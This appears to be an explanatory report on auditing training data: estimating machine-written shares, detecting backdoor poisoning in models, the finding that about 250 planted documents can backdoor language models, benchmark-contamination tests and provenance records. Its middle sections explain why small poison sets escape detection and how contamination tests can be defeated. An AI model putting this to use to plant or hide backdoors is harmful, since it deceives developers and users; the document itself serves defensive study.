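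The share of machine-written sentences in a collection, α, is easier to estimate than the authorship of any one sentence. Suppose an adjective occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine sentences, and 1,400 of the 100,000 sentences in a collection contain it. That is 1.4%, a tenth of the way from 1% to 5%, so the best estimate of α is 10%. Its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and more sentences would reduce it further. But a sentence that contains the word has only a 36% chance of being machine-written, and one without it has a 10% chance, so no single sentence can be judged with confidence. The estimate of α is still fairly precise because chance variation in single sentences averages out across the collection.

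Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine reviews in known proportions. Its estimates of the machine-written share were within 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and within 2.4 for conferences outside its training data. The best detector that classifies each text separately was off by up to 6.2 and 11.2 points on the same task. Counting words also takes about ten million times less computation than running such a detector, which matters for a large corpus.

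| Conference | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robot learning) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | – | 16.9% |

The true share was presumably close to zero before ChatGPT, so the middle column shows roughly what the method estimates in that case. Reviews for the *Nature* group of journals showed no significant increase.

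These estimates measure wording rather than honesty. Correcting a review's grammar with ChatGPT hardly raised the estimate, but reviews that a model expanded from the reviewer's own notes were counted almost entirely as machine-written. A reviewer who read the paper carefully and had a model write up their notes is therefore counted the same as one who had a model write the review without reading the paper.

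### Errors that more data cannot remove

The method depends on both reference samples being accurate. In the example with one adjective, suppose human writers have started using the word slightly more often, in 1.2% of their sentences. The estimate rises from 10% to 14.5%, and a larger collection does not correct it. A detector that judges documents separately has the same weakness, but the small standard error of a collection-level estimate makes the mistake easier to overlook.

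Writing habits differ between groups as well as over time. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applies the method to scientific publications by country and field, once with a single human-written reference for all groups and once with a separate reference for each. It also runs both versions on publications from 2021, before ChatGPT, as a placebo test. If a group appears to have used AI in 2021, its authors write differently from the reference. An analyst could run the same test on web pages saved before November 2022.

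Web text poses two further problems. It comes from many different models, whereas Liang and colleagues studied reviews from a period when ChatGPT dominated the market. They found that a reference sample from GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but this is little evidence about models released since. People may also pick up words from the machine text they read, in which case "meticulous" gradually stops being informative. The analyst needs new machine samples for each generation of models and, if possible, some recent text that is known to be human. The second is becoming difficult to find. (The same problem affects anyone who uses the method on the written answers of paid annotators.)

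### Planted examples as outliers inside the model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from planted training examples and shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. The model otherwise performs normally, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed to look for the planted examples in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts each input. Their procedure was designed for image classifiers:

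1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For all examples with the same label, record the representation R from one of the model's later layers, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

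The number removed for each label is 1.5 times the largest number of planted examples that the analyst considers possible.

The procedure works on the model's representations because training amplifies any feature that reliably predicts the label, even a small mark that hardly changes the image. When Tran and colleagues applied the procedure to the images themselves, the signal was too weak to detect.

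If a fraction w of the examples is planted and their average lies a distance s from that of the rest, they add w(1 − w)s² to the variance in that direction. The same term appeared in the comparison of hospitals, where the extra spread hid the affected sources. Here it exposes them, because the procedure looks for the direction with the greatest spread. However, the term shrinks as w does, so a rarer group has to lie further away. Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups can be separated almost completely if

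s² ≥ 6σ²/w

where σ is the largest standard deviation within either group in any direction.

| Planted share of a label's examples | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |

The guarantee covers the worst case, and Tran and colleagues did not try to minimize the constant, so shorter distances may be enough in practice. The required distance would still grow quickly as the share falls.

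Tests of the procedure used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Each test added 250 or 500 planted images (reported as 5% and 10%) to one label. When 500 were added, the removal step left at most seven. When 250 were added, it usually left fewer than ten, but in one case it left 57. In the two worst cases, the first model had also learned the backdoor least well, which makes sense if the procedure depends on what the model has learned. After retraining, the backdoors had almost no effect.

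The procedure produces many false alarms. To remove up to 500 planted images, it discards the 750 highest-scoring images for every label, or 7,500 in total, and at least 7,000 of these are genuine. The new models were as accurate as before, so CIFAR-10 evidently has enough images to lose this many without harm. Accuracy might fall if the procedure discarded genuine documents from a corpus that has few in some language or on some subject.

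### Activation clustering

A related method groups the examples instead of scoring them individually. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a model on the suspect data and collect the representations for each label. They reduce each representation to ten numbers, then split each label's examples into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that places every example in the group with the nearest average.

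Because k-means always returns two groups, even from clean data, the analyst has to decide whether either of them is planted. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- The sizes of the groups can give the planted one away. Clean data split into fairly equal groups, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a planted group contained about as many examples as someone had planted.
- The silhouette score measures how clearly the groups are separated. Clean labels scored at most 0.11 and most affected ones at least 0.15, but two affected labels scored 0.09 and 0.10.
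- The analyst can train another model without one of the groups and let it classify that group. If it mostly assigns a different label, the group is probably planted. This was the most reliable check, but it requires training a second model.

The method separated planted from genuine examples almost perfectly when 10 to 33% of a label's examples were planted. The separation was perfect on one of the three datasets, a set of film reviews in which about 10% of those labelled negative were planted.

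K-means has trouble isolating a planted group that makes up a small share of the data, because cutting a large group in half can reduce the spread within its groups more than separating a few distant examples. By a rough calculation for normally distributed data, the planted group must be about 3 standard deviations from the rest for k-means to isolate it if its share is 10%, and about 26 if its share is 0.1%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers may not separate the representations well.

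Small shares of poisoned data may have seemed unimportant in these early experiments because they often did not work. Chen and colleagues could not create a backdoor using their traffic-sign data when poisoned examples made up 10% or less of the target label's examples.

### Results on language models

Language models are easier to backdoor. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts the spectral signature method to models that process code, reports that its backdoors worked every time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

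Analysts of language models also have less information to use. The text used for a model's initial training has no labels, so it lacks ready-made groups in which planted examples might stand out. Detection should be easier in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model with a smaller set of examples, but general-purpose detectors have done poorly there too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on such data. In most settings, they found none of the planted examples. The best F1 score was 0.378 out of a maximum of 1, on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

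Some newer methods judge each example separately, so they can detect a planted example even if it isn't part of a large group. *GradSentry* (2026) examines each example's gradient, which describes how training on it would change the model. This change tends to be concentrated in a few directions for genuine examples and spread more evenly for planted ones. For code, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also considers static analysis tools, which scan programs for known security weaknesses and need no trained model. These tools can flag a single bad program among millions, but only if they recognise its weakness.

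### 250 documents among 156 million

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The paper reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, according to Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*.

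If all documents were equally long, that share would imply a corpus of about 156 million documents. Suppose each planted document differs from the average by d standard deviations on some measure, such as length or the frequency of a word. A pooled test on N documents, of which k are planted, then gives on average

z = kd/√N

With 250 planted documents and d = 1, z is 250/12,500, or 0.02. The planted documents would have to be 98 standard deviations from the average for z to be significant at the 5% level. Other simple checks are only slightly better.

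| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pooled test, planted documents off by 1 standard deviation | z = 0.02 |
| Reading 10,000 documents chosen at random | 1.6% chance of seeing any planted document |
| Classifier with 100% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity | About 156,500 flags, of which 250 are correct |

More data makes a pooled test more sensitive when the planted share is fixed, because k then grows in proportion to N. When the number of planted documents is fixed, z falls as the corpus grows. In a corpus 20 times smaller, the same 250 documents would give a z of 0.09, which is more than four times as high but still far too low to detect them.

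### Near-duplicates

A search for near-duplicates depends much less on the documents' share of the corpus, because it compares documents with each other instead of with an average. If the 250 documents were nearly identical, they would match each other in a corpus of any size. Developers use the same kind of search to remove repeated pages and look for benchmark questions.

One common approach cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and measures similarity as

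similarity = runs that occur in both documents/distinct runs in the two documents together

Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word text replaces 5 of its 96 five-word runs. The two versions then share 91 of 101 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Changing every fifth word leaves no run intact and reduces the similarity to 0, although a reader would still recognise the text.

A corpus of a billion documents has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to compare. MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers, chosen so that the probability of two documents matching on any given number equals their similarity. If each list has 100 numbers, the software can divide it into 20 blocks of five and compare only documents that match on at least one whole block. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 passes this filter more than 99.9% of the time, and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 passes about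 5% of the time.

As in opinion surveys, a match can have an innocent cause. News sites print the same agency reports, and thousands of programs include the same licence. Overlap with a benchmark can also be misleading. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) give the example of SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, which overlaps with any corpus that contains Wikipedia, even if the corpus contains none of the questions.

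A search for test questions in training data can miss those that someone has reworded or translated. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions the LLM Decontaminator, a tool that looks for rephrased test items, but like every search of this kind, it needs access to the training data.

### Comparing websites and contributors

Near matches are more suspicious when they come from sources that should be independent, such as 50 contributors who each claim to have written their own text. When contributors follow common instructions, an analyst can use the same methods as for hospitals, because the contributors do the same task and have fewer innocent reasons to differ.

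Websites need more careful comparison. An analyst can compare a site with others of the same kind, such as one recipe site with other recipe sites, or with its own past. Comparing a site with its own past removes most of the permanent differences between sites. If the mixture method estimates a site's machine-written share at 2% one year and 60% the next, the site has probably changed how it produces text, though the reason could be a new translation tool.

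The large number of websites also leads to false alarms. A z-score of 3.3 is unlikely to occur by chance among 60 hospitals, but among a million websites about a thousand would score that high or that low by chance. A stricter threshold avoids most of these false alarms, but the test can then no longer flag small sites.

### Testing a model for benchmark contamination

Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely search a corpus. They have to test the model itself to find out whether it was trained on a benchmark.

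Oren and colleagues base such a test on the order of the questions. If a benchmark lists its questions in random order, a model that has never seen the list has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model that memorised the file does. The simplest version of the test calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then repeats the calculation for many shuffled versions. The p-value is

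p = (1 + shuffled versions more probable than the published one)/(1 + all shuffled versions)

With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a version that divides the file into about 50 parts. For each part, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the mean difference is above zero. This version can give extremely small p-values without millions of shuffles.

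To measure its sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text plus ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 10⁻³⁸ or lower |

In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four. A single copy was not detected, but Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy barely raised a model's score.

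"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Across the 31 tests on these models, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so the paper treats the result as borderline.

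### When the order is not random

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is random. The test flagged at least one of two control models on 14 of the 57 files that make up MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Neither model could have seen the benchmark, because one was older and the other was trained only on medical literature. Something about these 14 files, such as similar questions next to each other, makes their published order more probable to any model.

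*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on benchmarks in many languages and reported contamination in every model it examined except the base version of Google's Gemma. This may be correct, but one of the benchmarks, XQUAD, asks several questions about each passage, and shuffling them would separate questions that belong together. Running the test on a model that cannot have seen the benchmark would show how much of the effect comes from this separation.

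The test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not provide. It detects only copies that keep the questions in their published order. A developer could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training, and a model that learned from reworded questions would also pass.

### Dataset inference

Other tests do not depend on order. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text. The difference is usually too small to judge a single text, so dataset inference combines many. It tests whether the model assigns higher probability, on average, to the suspect texts than to a reference set that was certainly not in its training data.

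Suppose training on texts makes them less surprising to a model by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A randomly chosen training text is then less surprising than a randomly chosen new text only 53% of the time. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the z-score of the difference is about 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. But if the new texts are a tenth of a standard deviation more surprising for some other reason, the test gives the same result for a model that has seen neither set. Collection-level estimates of machine-written text can also detect differences too small to see in single texts, and they also depend on having comparable reference texts.

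Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, examined how well this test and two alternatives work on real benchmarks:

- LLM Dataset Inference is the comparison just described. It declares contamination if the p-value is below 0.1.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases in which no unseen reference set exists. A small language model writes imitations of the suspect texts, and these serve as the reference. Because imitations are also recognisable from their wording, the method checks whether the audited model's reactions help to distinguish real texts from imitations better than the wording alone does.
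- CoDeC shows the model another text from the same dataset first. This usually helps with unfamiliar data but may not help, or may even hurt, if the model has memorised the dataset. The contamination score is the share of texts for which the model becomes less confident.

Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The table shows two of the experiments, which used models with published training data. In the first, Zarzecki and colleagues gave the methods 2,000 documents from each dataset, about as much text as a benchmark might contain. In the second, they asked which parts of three benchmarks OLMo 2 had trained on.

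| Correct results | Pythia models, four text collections | OLMo 2 models, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 18 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always answering "not trained on" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

The last row is a simple calculation for comparison. Of the six benchmark parts, the three OLMo 2 models had trained on only the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have beaten all three methods.

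### Why the methods failed

LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pythia models because the reference texts came from the same collections as the suspect texts. Benchmarks have no such reference, but their designers usually publish separate training and test questions, so Zarzecki and colleagues used the test questions as the reference for the training questions. On MMLU and DROP, the method wrongly identified all three OLMo 2 models as trained on the training questions. This error probably occurred because the two sets differ in difficulty or style.

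The method also missed real cases. In another experiment, it detected none of the seven medical models, all of which had trained on the questions in MedQA-USMLE, a medical examination set.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed for lack of data. A language model trained on 2,000 documents imitated them so poorly that a classifier could recognise the imitations from their wording alone, with an area under the curve of 0.79 to 0.90. Adding information from the audited model barely improved the classification. Zarzecki and colleagues then used imitations from a model trained on nearly the full collections, which is more text than any benchmark contains. The areas fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 of 32.

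CoDeC gave higher scores on average to collections used for a model's initial training than to benchmarks used only for evaluation. But it gave almost the same score to the trained and untrained parts of one dataset, so its result in the Pythia experiment was "trained on" every time. An auditor usually needs to know whether a model saw the test questions specifically, because training on the official training questions is normally allowed.

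Zarzecki and colleagues ran the methods with default settings, so tuning might improve the results. They also tested models from commercial developers that do not disclose their training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every model family on GSM8K except Google's Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those questions. This is weak evidence, because the same method often missed real training on the medical questions.

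### What provenance records would add

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace openness about where training data came from. A provenance record for a corpus would list each document's source, collection date, contributor and processing history. It would also contain a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if even one character does.

With such records, an auditor could replace several of the estimates above with a search of the listed documents for a benchmark's questions, including near-duplicates. The result would not depend on the order of the questions or on finding a perfect reference set, and a single copy would be as easy to find as ten. A developer that does not want to publish its data could let an outside auditor run the search on its computers.

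If someone discovers a compromised website or contributor, records would also let the developer find and remove every document from that source and identify which models had trained on them. Tran and colleagues removed nearly all the planted data in their image experiments without records, so Sackley's claim that planted data cannot be filtered out later is too pessimistic for those experiments. But when planted data makes up only 0.00016% of the corpus, a developer who does not know the source has little chance of filtering it out.

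A record of origin does not show that a document is true, harmless or written by a person. If someone plants a text on a website, the record will still correctly list that website as the source. Contributors can also falsely claim to have written a text themselves, though the mixture method may still detect a high share of machine-written text across their submissions.

A small random sample can show whether errors in the records are widespread. If an auditor draws 300 documents, compares their hashes with those of independently archived copies and finds no mismatch, the share of wrong records is probably below 1%. But the sample would almost certainly miss a forgery that altered only 250 of 156 million records.
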